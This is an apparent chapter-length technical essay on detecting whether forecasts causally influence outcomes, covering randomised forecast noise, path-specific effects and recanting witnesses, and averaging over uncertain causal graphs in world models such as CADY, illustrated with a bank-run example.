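Many deployed forecasters are programs that always return the same output for the same inputs X. Their forecasts never vary separately from those inputs, so records of their use can't separate the effect of a forecast F on the outcome Y from the effects of the inputs themselves. Publishing forecasts that do not follow from X is a way to check a finished posterior, and for these forecasters it is also the only way to learn whether the arrow F → Y exists.

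Most of the bank examples so far included a small random amount in each forecast. Without it, F is exactly 0.6X, and every pair of strengths with a + 0.6b = 0.78 fits the records. The true pair is a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, but the records also fit a = 0.78 and b = 0, where nobody reads the forecast, and a = 0 and b = 1.3, where weakness is harmless in itself and depositors react only to the forecast. For a bank with X = 1, the path-cut forecast under these pairs is 0.6, 0.78 and 0 respectively. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, in general, no number of records can determine the effect of a deterministic forecast.

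A trained model can easily end up with the last pair. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues studied a method they call predicting from predictions, in which an ordinary supervised model learns to predict the outcome with the published forecast as an extra input. They took features from US census data, trained one predictor to act as the deployed forecaster, and simulated outcomes that depended on both the features and the forecast. They then replaced that forecaster with a very different one and measured the model's accuracy. When the original forecaster was a deterministic linear function, the model's predictions depended only on the forecast, not on the features. After the switch, it was less accurate than a model trained without the forecasts. A path-cutting objective that relied on such a model would produce a forecast of average withdrawals for every bank, however weak.

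The records also cannot show whether the d-separation condition of Boeken and colleagues holds, under which the forecast affects runs only through the central bank's decision. If F is always 0.6X, cases with the same X and the same decision all have the same forecast, so comparing them cannot show whether runs still depend on the forecast.

### A posterior that stops moving

To see how such records affect a posterior over graphs, suppose two graphs have equal prior probability. In the first, the arrow F → Y is missing and Y = cX + noise. In the second, Y = aX + bF + noise. The coefficients a, b and c have independent standard normal priors.

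Since F = 0.6X, the second graph also makes withdrawals proportional to X, with slope s = a + 0.6b. The graphs differ only in how plausible they made each slope before the data arrived. The prior variance is 1 for c and 1 + 0.6² = 1.36 for s. Once there are enough records to fix the slope at 0.78, the ratio of the marginal likelihoods, called the Bayes factor, is the ratio of the two prior densities at 0.78:

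[exp(−0.78²/2.72) / √1.36] ÷ exp(−0.78²/2) ≈ 0.93.

The probability of the arrow is therefore 0.93/1.93, or about 0.48, and it stays there however many records arrive. The data never narrow b, so neither the usual penalty for an extra arrow nor any support for it builds up. (This tie differs from Markov equivalence, since the two graphs link different pairs of variables. Knowing the time order doesn't break it.)

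If the arrow exists, the posterior for a is centred on 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.51, so the 95% range for the path-cut slope runs from −0.43 to 1.58. This range shows how uncertain the slope is, which is much better than the spread of 0.01 around the wrong value from an ensemble without the arrow. But the arrow's posterior probability, here 48%, comes almost entirely from the designer's prior, so a supervisor would be wrong to treat it as a finding. If the designer starts with a 90% probability for the arrow, the posterior gives 89%. With the sparse prior for 20 variables, it gives about 4%. Even at equal odds, a vaguer prior for b, with a standard deviation of 10, lowers the arrow's probability to 18%.

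A system may have to act before anyone breaks the tie, but there are several ways to break it.

### Variation that separates a forecast from its inputs

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three situations in which records of inputs, forecasts and outcomes do determine the forecast's effect.

One source of evidence about a forecast's influence is randomness in the deployed forecasts. It requires that, for every value of the inputs, the old rule had some chance of publishing whatever the new rule would publish. This condition is hard to meet for a path-cutting objective, where the "new rule" is the default forecast. A bank with X = 2 normally gets a forecast of 1.2. If the random part has a standard deviation of 0.1, the default of 0 is twelve standard deviations away and will in practice never appear in the records. Estimating depositors' reaction to the default then requires assuming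 that their reaction is linear in the forecast down to 0. To observe that reaction, the forecaster would have to publish the default on randomly chosen occasions.

The random part must also be unrelated to anything else that affects withdrawals. Earlier, the bank's forecasts varied because of rounding or late revisions. If the revisions reflect late news about the bank, they aren't random. Suppose the news raises the forecast and, apart from any reaction to the forecast, raises withdrawals by the same amount. A regression then estimates b as 1.3 and a as 0, and the path-cut forecast is 0 for every bank.

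Another situation arises when the deployed forecaster is overparameterised, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues define as being a more complicated function of the inputs than the inputs' direct effect on the outcome. Suppose the bank publishes 0.6X + 0.1X² and the designer knows that the direct effect of weakness on withdrawals is linear. Withdrawals will contain a 0.03X² term that can only have come through the forecast, so b must be 0.03/0.1 = 0.3. This result depends heavily on the direct effect being linear. If very weak banks lose deposits disproportionately, the direct effect could itself contain the 0.03X² term, and the records would look the same with b = 0.

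The theorem requires the direct effect to come from a restricted set of functions that can't reproduce the deployed forecaster. This is a problem for large learned world models, because a neural network flexible enough to imitate the forecaster doesn't meet that requirement.

In the last situation, the forecast has only a few possible values. If the bank publishes a red flag whenever X exceeds 1, two banks with X = 0.99 and X = 1.01 are almost equally weak but get different forecasts. A jump in withdrawals at X = 1 then measures the flag's effect, provided nothing else changes abruptly there. If a regulator also started inspections at that threshold, the jump could reflect the inspections as well. The jump gives the flag's effect only for banks near X = 1, unless one also assumes that the effects of weakness and of the flag add together.

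Any one of these features was enough in the census simulations. When the researchers added noise to the forecasts, gave the deployed forecaster squared features or rounded its output, a model trained by predicting from predictions was as accurate under the new forecaster as one trained on that forecaster's own data. Even small amounts of noise were enough. However, these tests used up to 200,000 records, and the simulations were built to satisfy the learner's assumptions. With 5,000 records, errors grew as the new forecaster differed more from the old one, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend changing deployed forecasts gradually.

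Twice a year, Wisconsin's schools received a list of pupils marked green, yellow or red according to their predicted risk of not graduating on time (The Markup, *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, 2023). *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with nearly a decade of data. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the evaluation used predicting from predictions to test whether the forecasts influenced graduation. If the system worked, its warnings should have been self-defeating. Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts* reports the finding that the system had not improved graduation for pupils it marked as high risk.

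The reason is harder to establish. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the state gave schools no instructions for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what schools did. Schools may have ignored the labels, or they may have acted on them without success. A path-cutting objective needs only the label's total influence on graduation, so the reason matters little as long as schools' behavior stays the same. It would matter once the state told schools what to do with a red label.

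### Changing the deployed rule

Each replacement of a forecaster is a kind of experiment. While the bank publishes 0.6X, withdrawals have a slope on X of a + 0.6b = 0.78. When it switches to 0.78X, the slope becomes a + 0.78b = 0.834. Subtracting gives 0.18b = 0.054, so b = 0.3 and a = 0.6.

As with the drift between refits, this works only if nothing else, such as depositors' mood, changed between the two periods. Returning to the old rule for a third period would help, since an unrelated change in mood is unlikely to reverse on the day the old rule returns. Using both rules at the same time, each in randomly chosen branches, is better still.

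The table shows how many records each approach needs before an influence of 0.3 lies three standard errors from zero. Noise in withdrawals has a standard deviation of 1, and depositors react linearly to forecasts.

| How the forecast varies | Records needed | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise added, standard deviation 0.1 | 10,000 | none |
| Deterministic rule 0.6X + 0.1X² | 5,000 | weakness has a straight-line effect |
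| Red flag above X = 1, which adds 0.3 to withdrawals | 1,300 | weakness has a straight-line effect |
| Rule changes from 0.6X to 0.78X | 12,300 over both periods | nothing else changed |
| Rule changes from 0.6X to 0 | 1,100 over both periods | nothing else changed |

Publishing the default forecast for a while is therefore far more informative than waiting for the next retrained model. The next retraining step, from 0.78X to 0.834X, is smaller and would need about 137,000 records.

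### Adding noise on purpose

Adding deliberate noise to predictions is the method that needs the fewest assumptions. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposed it for systems such as search engines, where many predictive models feed into one another and engineers cannot list all the ways a prediction might affect later data. The method adds a small random number to each published prediction, records it, and checks whether the system's later predictions depend on it. Because the number is independent of everything else, any dependence must come from the world's reaction to the published prediction, even if nobody knew in advance how that reaction would affect later data.

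The same regression works with outcomes instead of later predictions. By the earlier formula, 10,000 cases give b a standard error of 0.1, a third of its true value, if the analyst first removes the part of withdrawals that X predicts. Otherwise that part adds to the noise, and the same precision requires about 16,000 cases.

The graph posterior now starts to change. The table shows the probability that the arrow exists, under the priors used above, if the estimate of b is exactly 0.3.

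| Cases with added noise | Standard error of b | Probability of the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | undetermined | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 33% |
| 5,000 | 0.14 | 59% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 91% |
| 20,000 | 0.07 | 99.8% |

The probability that the graph should include an arrow from the forecast to the outcome falls at first. After 1,000 cases, the data have ruled out very strong influences but not zero influence, which favours the graph without the arrow. A designer who deleted the arrow after a short trial would be worse off than one who ran no trial.

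Wager and colleagues tested their method on about 100,000 records from a working search-engine classifier. They added artificial feedback to half the records, using rules that violated their model's assumptions, and used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the classifier's log-odds scale. The method recovered the general shape of the feedback, including a jump, but not its overall level, because small changes to a forecast show how outcomes vary with its value, not what would happen without a forecast. Added noise can therefore help a designer estimate withdrawals under a default forecast of 0, but if the default is no forecast, estimating them requires withholding forecasts from some branches.

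The method can also give wrong estimates when people interact. Suppose a branch's own forecast accounts for 0.1 of the influence, and the average forecast across all branches accounts for the other 0.2, because depositors talk to each other. If each of many branches gets its own independent noise, the noise almost cancels out in the bank-wide average, and the experiment measures only the 0.1. If the branches share the same X, the estimated path-cut slope is then 0.72 instead of 0.6. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues exclude such spill-overs from their model and leave them as an open problem. Changing the rule for whole cities at a time would capture more of the influence, but with far fewer independent cases.

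### What randomising costs

*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) explains that adding more noise to published predictions improves the measurement of feedback but makes the predictions worse. Wager and colleagues give a formula for comparing these two effects, and it fits the bank well. Ignoring the influence makes the path-cut forecast 0.78X instead of 0.6X, which gives an average squared error of 0.18² = 0.032. With 10,000 cases and noise of 0.1, the remaining error in the estimate adds 0.0036 and the noise itself adds 0.01, for a total of 0.0136. The best noise level would be slightly lower, at 0.077. With fewer than about 1,400 cases, no amount of noise brings the total below 0.032, but this comparison covers only accuracy and leaves out the benefit of removing the forecaster's incentive.

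A typical nudge of 0.1 changes the bank's withdrawals by only 0.03 standard deviations. If large errors are the main worry, the forecaster can add either +0.1 or −0.1 at random, which is just as informative and never moves a forecast by more than 0.1. But a small nudge can still have a large effect near a threshold, such as the 0.5 at which the central bank in the earlier example steps in. A forecaster that issues a single national forecast each month would also need more than 800 years to collect the 10,000 cases.

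A test from July 2026 uses much stronger randomisation. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, consider forecasts and outcomes that are both yes or no. Their method replaces the forecaster with a coin flip, so that half the cases get "yes" and half get "no" regardless of their features, and then uses a standard test to compare outcomes in the two groups. If the outcome has probability p₀ after a "no" and p₁ after a "yes", and s is their sum, the estimated number of cases needed in each group is

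N = 3.84 × s(2 − s) / [2(p₀ − p₁)²].

If a forecast of a run raises the run's probability from 10% to 20%, N is 98. If it raises the probability only to 11%, N is about 7,200. Both values are optimistic because they put the expected result exactly at the threshold for significance, so the test would detect the effect only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many cases.

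Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects that are too small to detect with a given amount of data. In their simulations, such regions remained even with 10,000 cases per group. They found no dataset designed to study the influence of forecasts, so they used real data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the forecast and a click as the outcome. Position had a detectable effect in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's section was tiny, and was detectable in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records. A position on a page isn't really a forecast, so this example tests the statistical method more than the idea that forecasts influence outcomes.

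The method can also miss a strong influence. If alarming forecasts increase withdrawals at weak banks and reduce them equally at strong ones, the two effects can cancel out in the average. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that in such cases their test can show that forecasts have an influence but can't rule one out. A negative result is therefore a poor reason to remove the arrow from forecast to outcome.

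They see an advantage in running the test before anyone trains or deploys a model. But people still have to receive the random forecasts and act on them, so the ethical problem remains. In their example of palliative care, a random forecast could help decide whether a patient gets treatment that might save their life. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that random credit scores would mean random interest rates, which regulation does not currently permit. A trial before launch may also underestimate the forecast's influence, because that influence depends on the forecaster's reach. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with traffic predictions, which affect the roads more when millions of drivers use them.

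Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that when a model's influence is subtle and experiments are costly or unethical, it may be wrong to deploy the model at all unless some other method can detect the influence. That seems too strict for a forecaster that could use small nudges, which have much smaller drawbacks than coin flips. The suggestion is more persuasive for rare forecasts with serious consequences, where nobody could collect enough cases.

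### Effects that no experiment can measure

With enough randomised forecasts, a designer can learn the bank's causal graph and the strength of every arrow in it. Even this isn't enough for some path-cutting objectives. The difficulty arises when the designer cuts only some of a forecast's influence.

Suppose an alarming forecast makes depositors nervous. Nervous depositors open an account at another bank, and a depositor withdraws money if they are nervous and have another account. The designer wants to cut the forecast's influence through the new accounts but keep the direct influence of nervousness. Computing the path-cut score requires the share of depositors who would withdraw if they heard the forecast but had only the accounts they would have had without it. Here are two models of how the forecast affects depositors.

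| Share of depositors | Model 1: without alarm → with alarm | Model 2: without alarm → with alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One third | nervous → calm | nervous → nervous |
| One third | calm → nervous | calm → nervous |
| One third | calm → nervous | calm → calm |

In both models, a third of depositors are nervous without the alarm and two thirds are nervous with it. Every experiment gives the same results in both models, including experiments that force people to open accounts. But the path-cut score depends on how many depositors are nervous with the alarm and would also have been nervous without it, which is none in Model 1 and a third in Model 2. An experimenter would have to observe the same person both with and without the alarm to tell the models apart.

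This example adapts a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, who found the general rule. Experiments can't identify a path-specific effect of X on Y if the graph contains a variable W, other than X, with all of these:

- a live path from X to W;
- a live path from W to Y;
- a path from W to Y that the designer has cut.

They call W, which is nervousness in the example, a "recanting witness" because it has to behave as if X had one value along one path and another value along the other. Experiments identify the effect if there is no such variable and no two variables share a hidden cause. Farquhar and colleagues cite this result in their paper on path-specific objectives, but they write that the effect is unidentifiable when there is *no* such variable. The "no" appears to be a slip, since they then name a recanting witness in their own graph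 and correctly conclude that their effects are not identifiable beyond a single time step.

Planning over several steps easily creates a recanting witness. Suppose this month's forecast changes how much the bank lends, and lending affects next month's withdrawals both directly and through depositors' confidence. If the designer wants to keep the direct effect but remove the effect through confidence, lending is a recanting witness.

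Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception. If the alarm changed everyone's nervousness by the same amount, we could calculate a person's nervousness without the alarm from their nervousness with it. This is why the effect along X → Z → W → Y in the earlier numerical example had a definite value of 6, even though Z was a recanting witness.

For other models, Farquhar and colleagues suggest making further assumptions about how the two hypothetical situations relate, which is reasonable in a simulator whose rules the designer wrote. Weaker assumptions would sometimes put bounds on the effect. A learned simulator gives a definite answer because it can run the same simulated depositor twice, but the choice between Model 1 and Model 2 was not based on the data. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) replaces such questions with ones that a future randomised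 trial could answer. The two approaches are closely linked unless there is a recanting witness.

A designer can avoid the problem by cutting only arrows that leave the forecast. Avin and colleagues show that every path-specific effect that experiments can identify is equivalent to one that cuts only arrows leaving the original cause. If the bank's designer cuts every path from the forecast to withdrawals, the target is average withdrawals under do(F = 0) for a given X, which the bank can measure by publishing a forecast of 0 on randomly chosen days.

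## Averaging over graphs in world models and decisions

Until the bank has published a forecast of 0 on enough randomly chosen days, it has to forecast without knowing whether the arrow F → Y exists. The standard Bayesian approach is model averaging, in which the system computes the path-cut forecast in each candidate graph and weights it by that graph's probability. This reduces the error from a missing arrow but doesn't eliminate it, because every graph that lacks the arrow still adds some of the forecast's influence to the average.

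### Averaging the path-cut forecast

Dhir, Diaconu and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning*, write the averaged prediction for an intervention do(x), given data D, as

p(y | do(x), D) = Σ P(G | D) ∫ p(y | do(x), θ, G) P(θ | G, D) dθ,

where the sum runs over graphs G. The integral averages over the parameters θ within one graph. Each graph uses its own parameters, so this differs from the shortcut described earlier, in which all graphs share one estimate of each arrow's strength.

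Take the forecaster that always publishes exactly 0.6X. With equal prior odds, the graph without the arrow had a posterior probability of 52%, and its path-cut slope is 0.78. The graph with the arrow had 48%, and its mean path-cut slope is 0.57. The average is

0.52 × 0.78 + 0.48 × 0.57 ≈ 0.68,

and the correct slope is 0.60. Choosing the more probable graph would have given 0.78, so averaging reduces the error from 0.18 to 0.08. About half of the depositors' reaction is still in the target.

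Averaging also gives a more realistic error bar. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* splits the variance of an averaged effect into parameter uncertainty within each graph and variation between the graphs' mean estimates. For the bank these are 0.127 and 0.011, which together give a standard deviation of 0.37. A designer who kept only the graph without the arrow would miss both sources of variance and see a spread of about 0.01.

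Averaging also weakens the retraining loop. Suppose the bank publishes 0.68X and refits on only the newest records, which have a slope of 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.68, or 0.80. The graph without the arrow now returns 0.80 and the graph with it returns 0.55. Their average is 0.68 again, so the forecast stays there instead of climbing to 0.857. (It stops this early partly by luck. The 0.55 comes from the priors, since these records can't separate the two strengths.)

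If the bank adds small random amounts to its forecasts, the average over the two graphs first moves away from the right answer, then eventually reaches it. The table combines the arrow probabilities from the earlier noise trial with the path-cut slopes in the two graphs.

| Cases with added noise | Probability of the arrow | Averaged path-cut slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 33% | 0.72 |
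| 5,000 | 59% | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 91% | 0.62 |
| 20,000 | 99.8% | 0.60 |

An average can also differ from the effect in every candidate graph. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* gives the example of three variables in a chain, where the effect of the first on the last is bc, the product of the two arrow strengths. Two other graphs fit the same passive data equally well, and the effect is zero in both. With equal weights the average is bc/3, which is wrong whichever graph is true, but it is still the best single guess if the penalty is squared error.

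Dhir and colleagues tested averaging with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. To generate each artificial training dataset, they sampled a graph, then mechanisms, then records and the results of an intervention. The network learned to produce the averaged prediction from the records without listing any graphs. Its prior is implicit in the mix of graphs and mechanisms in the training datasets.

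They scored each method by how improbable the true results of interventions were under its predictions, so lower scores are better. On three variables with smooth random mechanisms, a method that chose one graph scored 749, three existing methods that average over sampled graphs scored 629 to 644, and the transformer scored 564. With 40 variables, the single-graph method scored 986, two of the averaging methods scored about 712, and the transformer scored 666. But when neural networks generated the three-variable data, two of the three existing averaging methods did no better than the single-graph method, within the margin of error. The single-graph method also used a different search procedure, so the gaps don't isolate the benefit of averaging.

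Their simplest test most closely resembles the bank's situation. It used two variables, and passive data could not reveal which caused the other. As records accumulated, the transformer's answers approached the exact Bayesian average but stayed a fixed distance from the true effect. Adding just five records from a real intervention reduced that distance.

### When averaging beats choosing one graph

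Many systems still choose a single graph. *CASSANDRA* (2026), a method for building world models, asks a language model whether a proposed structure is plausible and uses the probability of a "yes" as its prior. It runs several searches in parallel from different starting graphs, but keeps only the most probable graph and fits neural networks to it. If that graph lacks an influence path, later steps give no weight to the possibility that the path exists.

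Kaptein (2025), in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, asks when this matters. The paper's example is a government that sees a correlation between job training and employment. Training may help people find work, or people with good prospects may be more likely to sign up. If the second explanation is right, expanding the programme achieves nothing. Kaptein finds that averaging over the two graphs is worthwhile under three conditions:

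- there is real uncertainty about which graph is right;
- the graphs imply substantially different effects, and so different actions;
- the loss is sensitive enough to the difference between those actions.

For squared error, the expected advantage of averaging over choosing one graph is (p × d)², where p is the rejected graph's probability and d is the gap between the two graphs' answers. For the bank this is (0.48 × 0.21)², or about 0.01. Averaging has no expected advantage if the rejected graph has zero probability or if both graphs give the same answer.

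Kaptein gives a different formula, meant to set a minimum gain from averaging for any sufficiently sensitive loss. It multiplies the sensitivity, the gap between the best actions, the smaller graph probability and the chance of choosing the wrong graph. The formula can't hold in general. Suppose an action a lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 − a under one graph and a under the other. If the graphs have probabilities of 60% and 40%, averaging over them and choosing one both select a = 1, so the gain is zero, but the formula gives at least 0.16.

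The main theorem, which is safer, is that the action that minimises the average loss, weighted by the graph posterior, is optimal. *Bayesian Model Averaging for Causality Estimation and its Approximation* (2021) relies on the same standard result from decision theory. Kaptein's version assumes that the candidates include the true model and that the analyst's priors over graphs and parameters match the process that generated the world. A companion theorem about "frequentist" risk also averages over worlds drawn from that prior, so it doesn't guarantee that averaging over graphs will do best in any particular world. At the bank, the arrow's probability comes almost entirely from the designer's prior, and nobody knows whether that prior matches the real process.

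Kaptein also ran 6,400 simulations with datasets of 10 to 500 records. X caused Y in about half of them, and Y caused X in the rest. Two discovery methods estimated the probability of each direction by resampling the data 100 times. Averaging reduced the loss by a mean of 0.103, with a reduction of 0.144 for one discovery method and 0.062 for the other. The reduction was larger in small samples, where the direction was less certain. It also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.325 for the method that gained more.

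The scoring makes the size of these gains hard to interpret. Kaptein derives the best action by weighing the effect against the cost of acting, but scores each action by its distance from that best action plus the cost again. Counting the cost twice favors smaller actions, and averaging makes actions smaller. Suppose the cost setting is 0.9 and the graph with an effect is true and has a probability of 60%. Choosing that graph leads to exactly the right action, but its loss is 0.9 times the square of that action. Averaging leads to an action 60% as large, which has a lower loss of 0.40 times the same square.

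Kaptein acknowledges that there is no general method yet for assigning trustworthy probabilities to graphs, and that choosing one graph may work better than averaging if the probabilities are badly calibrated.

### Rare and costly errors

Whether averaging over graphs is cautious depends on what the system averages. Kaptein gives an example in which two equally probable graphs imply effects of opposite sign, and the decision-maker incurs a large penalty unless the effect is big enough in either direction. Kaptein says averaging may lead to an action near zero, which incurs the penalty under both graphs. This happens if the system averages the actions that are best under each graph. If it instead averages the losses, as Kaptein's own definition requires, the result shows that any large enough action avoids the penalty whichever graph is right. A planner should therefore evaluate each candidate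 action under every graph instead of averaging the best action from each.

Averaging losses can still lead to a choice that risks an unlikely disaster. Suppose the bank gains 1 by lending out its spare cash if depositors ignore its forecasts, and loses 10 if they react. On average, lending is better whenever the arrow's probability is below 1/11, or about 9%. With equal prior odds, the arrow had a probability of 48%, so the bank would keep the cash. With the sparse prior for 20 variables, the same records gave the arrow a probability of about 4%, so the bank would lend, with an expected gain of 0.56.

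Lending would be reasonable if the 4% were a measured frequency and the bank made many such decisions. But the 4% mostly reflects a preference for simple graphs, and a bank may not survive its first large loss. The bank could instead require an acceptable result in every graph that remains plausible, whatever its exact probability.

Average effects can also hide harm when the graph is known. If one action succeeds in 50% of cases and another in 60%, switching to the second might harm nobody, or it might turn success into failure in as many as 40% of cases and failure into success in 50%. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) presents a robot world model designed around this problem. The model infers the hidden physical situation, such as an object's mass and friction, and simulates every candidate action in that same situation. The planner rejects a switch if it would too often do worse than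 the current plan. As with the nervous depositors earlier, passive data can't determine how often a switch would do worse, so the limit on harm depends on the model's assumptions about the hidden situation.

### Planning with a belief over graphs

A world model has to predict many steps ahead, and its uncertainty about the graph should carry through all of them. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (Ross and Pineau, 2012, dating from 2008) showed how an agent can learn a graph and plan with it at the same time. The agent's world is a factored decision process, in which the state is a list of variables and each variable's next value depends on only some of the current ones.

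1. Draw eight or ten graphs from the prior and give them equal weight. For each graph, keep counts of how often each outcome followed each combination of parent values.
2. After every real step, raise the weights of the graphs that predicted it well and update the counts.
3. If the whole set has been predicting badly, draw new graphs by Markov chain Monte Carlo, using the full history.
4. To choose an action, simulate a few steps ahead. Draw a graph according to the weights, draw the next state from it, and update the weights as if that step had really happened.

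Ross and Pineau tested this on simulated computer networks in which a failed machine can cause its neighbours to fail. At each step, the agent gained a reward of 1 for each running machine and lost 1 for each reboot. It didn't know which machines were connected. In a line of ten machines, it reached the best possible return within 200 steps, as fast as an agent that knew the connections. In a tree of 13 machines, an agent that let every variable depend on every other had not improved after 1,500 steps.

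In the densest network, which had 12 machines, the agent that started without the graph learned to predict the network's behaviour sooner than the agent that was given the correct one, even though the graphs it inferred were still far from correct. Simple wrong graphs have fewer parameters, so they need less data. That helps when the goal is to keep computers running, but a path-cutting objective needs the arrows to be right, and accurate predictions and high rewards don't show that they are.

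*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (Katt, Oliehoek and Amato, 2018) extended the approach to worlds that the agent can only partly observe. In one test, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold behind the other. The agent receives a penalty of 100 for opening the tiger's door and a reward of 10 for finding the gold. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the tiger's position with 85% accuracy. The researchers added seven irrelevant variables, and the agent initially assigned a 50% probability to each possible arrow into the sound it heard.

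The full method learned to solve this. A version that never drew new graphs usually did too, but in some runs none of its remaining graphs had the arrow from the tiger's position to the sound. The agent then learned nothing from listening and opened doors at random, for an expected return of −45. The true graph had been among the candidates and the data supported it, but the agent lost it because it kept only a limited sample of graphs and never added new ones. A bank's model could lose an influence path in the same way, and the average over its remaining graphs would then leave out that path's effect.

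More recent theory often avoids the problem by taking the causal graph as given. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) let an agent keep a joint belief about the current state and about how the world's mechanisms may have changed, and prove that a standard family of planning methods still applies. The changes they consider alter how a variable responds to its existing parents but can't give it a new one.

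### CADY: sampled graphs inside a neural network

In *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning*, Murillo-González, Xu and Liu (2025) represented uncertainty about graphs in a neural world model for robots. Their system, CADY, allows arrows only from the current state and action to the next state.

CADY first trains a network in which every input can affect every output. It then applies integrated gradients, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The method multiplies each input's difference from a reference value, here zero, by the output's average sensitivity to that input along the straight line from the reference to the actual data. In a linear model, the result is the coefficient times the input.

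CADY turns these scores into arrow probabilities. It takes the cube root of each score's size, so that one strong input does not dominate, divides by the largest, and limits the result to between 2% and 98%. A second network makes the predictions. Its encoder converts the state and action into a list of features, and a separate decoder for each variable of the next state predicts that variable's mean and variance. Before each prediction, CADY draws a mask of zeros and ones from the arrow probabilities that switches off some of the features each decoder receives. A planner then uses this model to search for good action sequences, as in PETS, the probabilistic ensemble described earlier.

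To test whether keeping many graphs helps, the researchers also ran the system with one fixed graph. Performance fell by 3.2% on Cartpole, where a moving cart balances a pole, and by 5.8% on Pusher, where a robot arm pushes an object to a target. They repeated each task ten times but give no margin of error for these small differences.

In training, CADY learned faster than six other methods on Cartpole and did about as well on Pusher. On Pusher, it needed about a twentieth as much computation as PETS, the best of the six. When the researchers added noise to the measured state, CADY's performance fell by 13% less than PETS's on Pusher and 1.2% less on Cartpole. They also simulated a wheeled robot on two missions over uneven ground, the second with a steep climb. The table shows how often the robot completed each mission as noise in its estimated position increased.

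| Noise variance | Mission 1: CADY | Mission 1: PETS | Mission 2: CADY | Mission 2: PETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 45% | 68% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 68% | 65% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 75% | 28% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 88% | 17% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 93% | 5% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 40% | 3% | 15% |
| 1 | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CADY did much better overall, but PETS did better on Mission 2 at noise levels of 0.2 and 0.5. The rates are consistent with 40 runs per setting, which would mean PETS succeeded three times to CADY's two at 0.2, and six times to CADY's one at 0.5. PETS also improved on Mission 1 as noise rose from 0 to 0.2. Its failures without noise must have had another cause, so the table is not a clean test of robustness to noise.

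Murillo-González and colleagues say that CADY draws on causal ideas without strictly following causal theory, and that integrated gradients was not designed as a test of causation. In the bank example, if F is always 0.6X, then X and F become identical once CADY has rescaled them to the same spread. A linear network that starts with weights near zero then splits the slope of 0.78 equally between them, and X → Y and F → Y both get the maximum probability of 98%. This would happen with a thousand records or a million, whether or not depositors read the forecasts. The exact posterior gave F → Y a probability of 48%. CADY's 98% would keep the influence path in the model, but the path-cut slope would be about 0.39 instead of 0.60.

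A true arrow can also get too low a probability. On Cartpole, where the researchers knew the true graph, this happened to the arrow from the pole's rotation speed to the cart's next speed. They suspect the data contained weaker evidence for it. A forecast's influence on its outcome is likely to leave weak evidence too.

Even a zero in the mask doesn't reliably cut a path, because the encoder can mix all its inputs and nothing in the design forces each feature to carry only its matching variable. Switching off the feature assigned to F could leave information about F in the other features.

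Like many of the approximations described earlier, CADY treats the arrows as independent of one another. It also draws a new mask at every simulated step. Suppose an arrow has a 50% chance of existing and, if it exists, adds 0.3 to withdrawals every month, and the bank fails if the total increase passes 2.5 within ten months. If each simulation keeps one graph throughout, half of them correctly end in failure. If each month gets a new draw, the bank fails only when the arrow appears in at least nine of the ten months, which happens in about 1% of simulations. The average increase is 1.5 either way, so the difference would not affect a planner that used only the average.

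Katt and colleagues avoid this by drawing one graph at the start of each simulation and keeping it to the end. Ross and Pineau redraw the graph at each step, but their simulated steps also update the weights, so if the influence appears in one month, it becomes more probable in the next. CADY's probabilities stay fixed during planning.

In the remaining tests of CADY, the researchers changed how strongly the wheeled robot responded to its controls, without giving the model this information. CADY's prediction errors rose less than those of the other methods. These results are useful for a robot with poor sensors or slippery wheels, but they don't show whether CADY would find an influence that its training data barely reveal, because the researchers never tested it on one.

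### Policies that take a graph as input

Randomly switching off inputs during training is also a common regulariser, called dropout, so part of CADY's advantage may have little to do with causes. The researchers did not compare it with a model whose masks were equally sparse but uninformative, which would separate the two explanations. An earlier paper, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), did compare dropout with a search for the right graph, in systems that learn to act by copying an expert. In its example, a driving system's input includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The system learns to brake when the light is on, and on the road it fails to brake for pedestrians.

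"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" trains a single network to imitate the expert under every possible graph. Each of the n observed variables may or may not influence the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ graphs. The network receives a mask that represents one graph, drawn at random during training, and the observations that the mask includes. The resulting policy is conditioned on the graph, so changing the mask changes which variables it responds to.

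To find the right mask, they ran the policy in the environment, using one graph throughout each episode. A simple regression then estimated how much including each variable raised or lowered the total reward, and later episodes favoured the more promising graphs. The final system used only the most probable graph. On two control tasks, this search recovered the true causes within tens of episodes. Dropout also helped on those tasks, but significantly less. The search improved performance on all three Atari games, while dropout improved it on only one.

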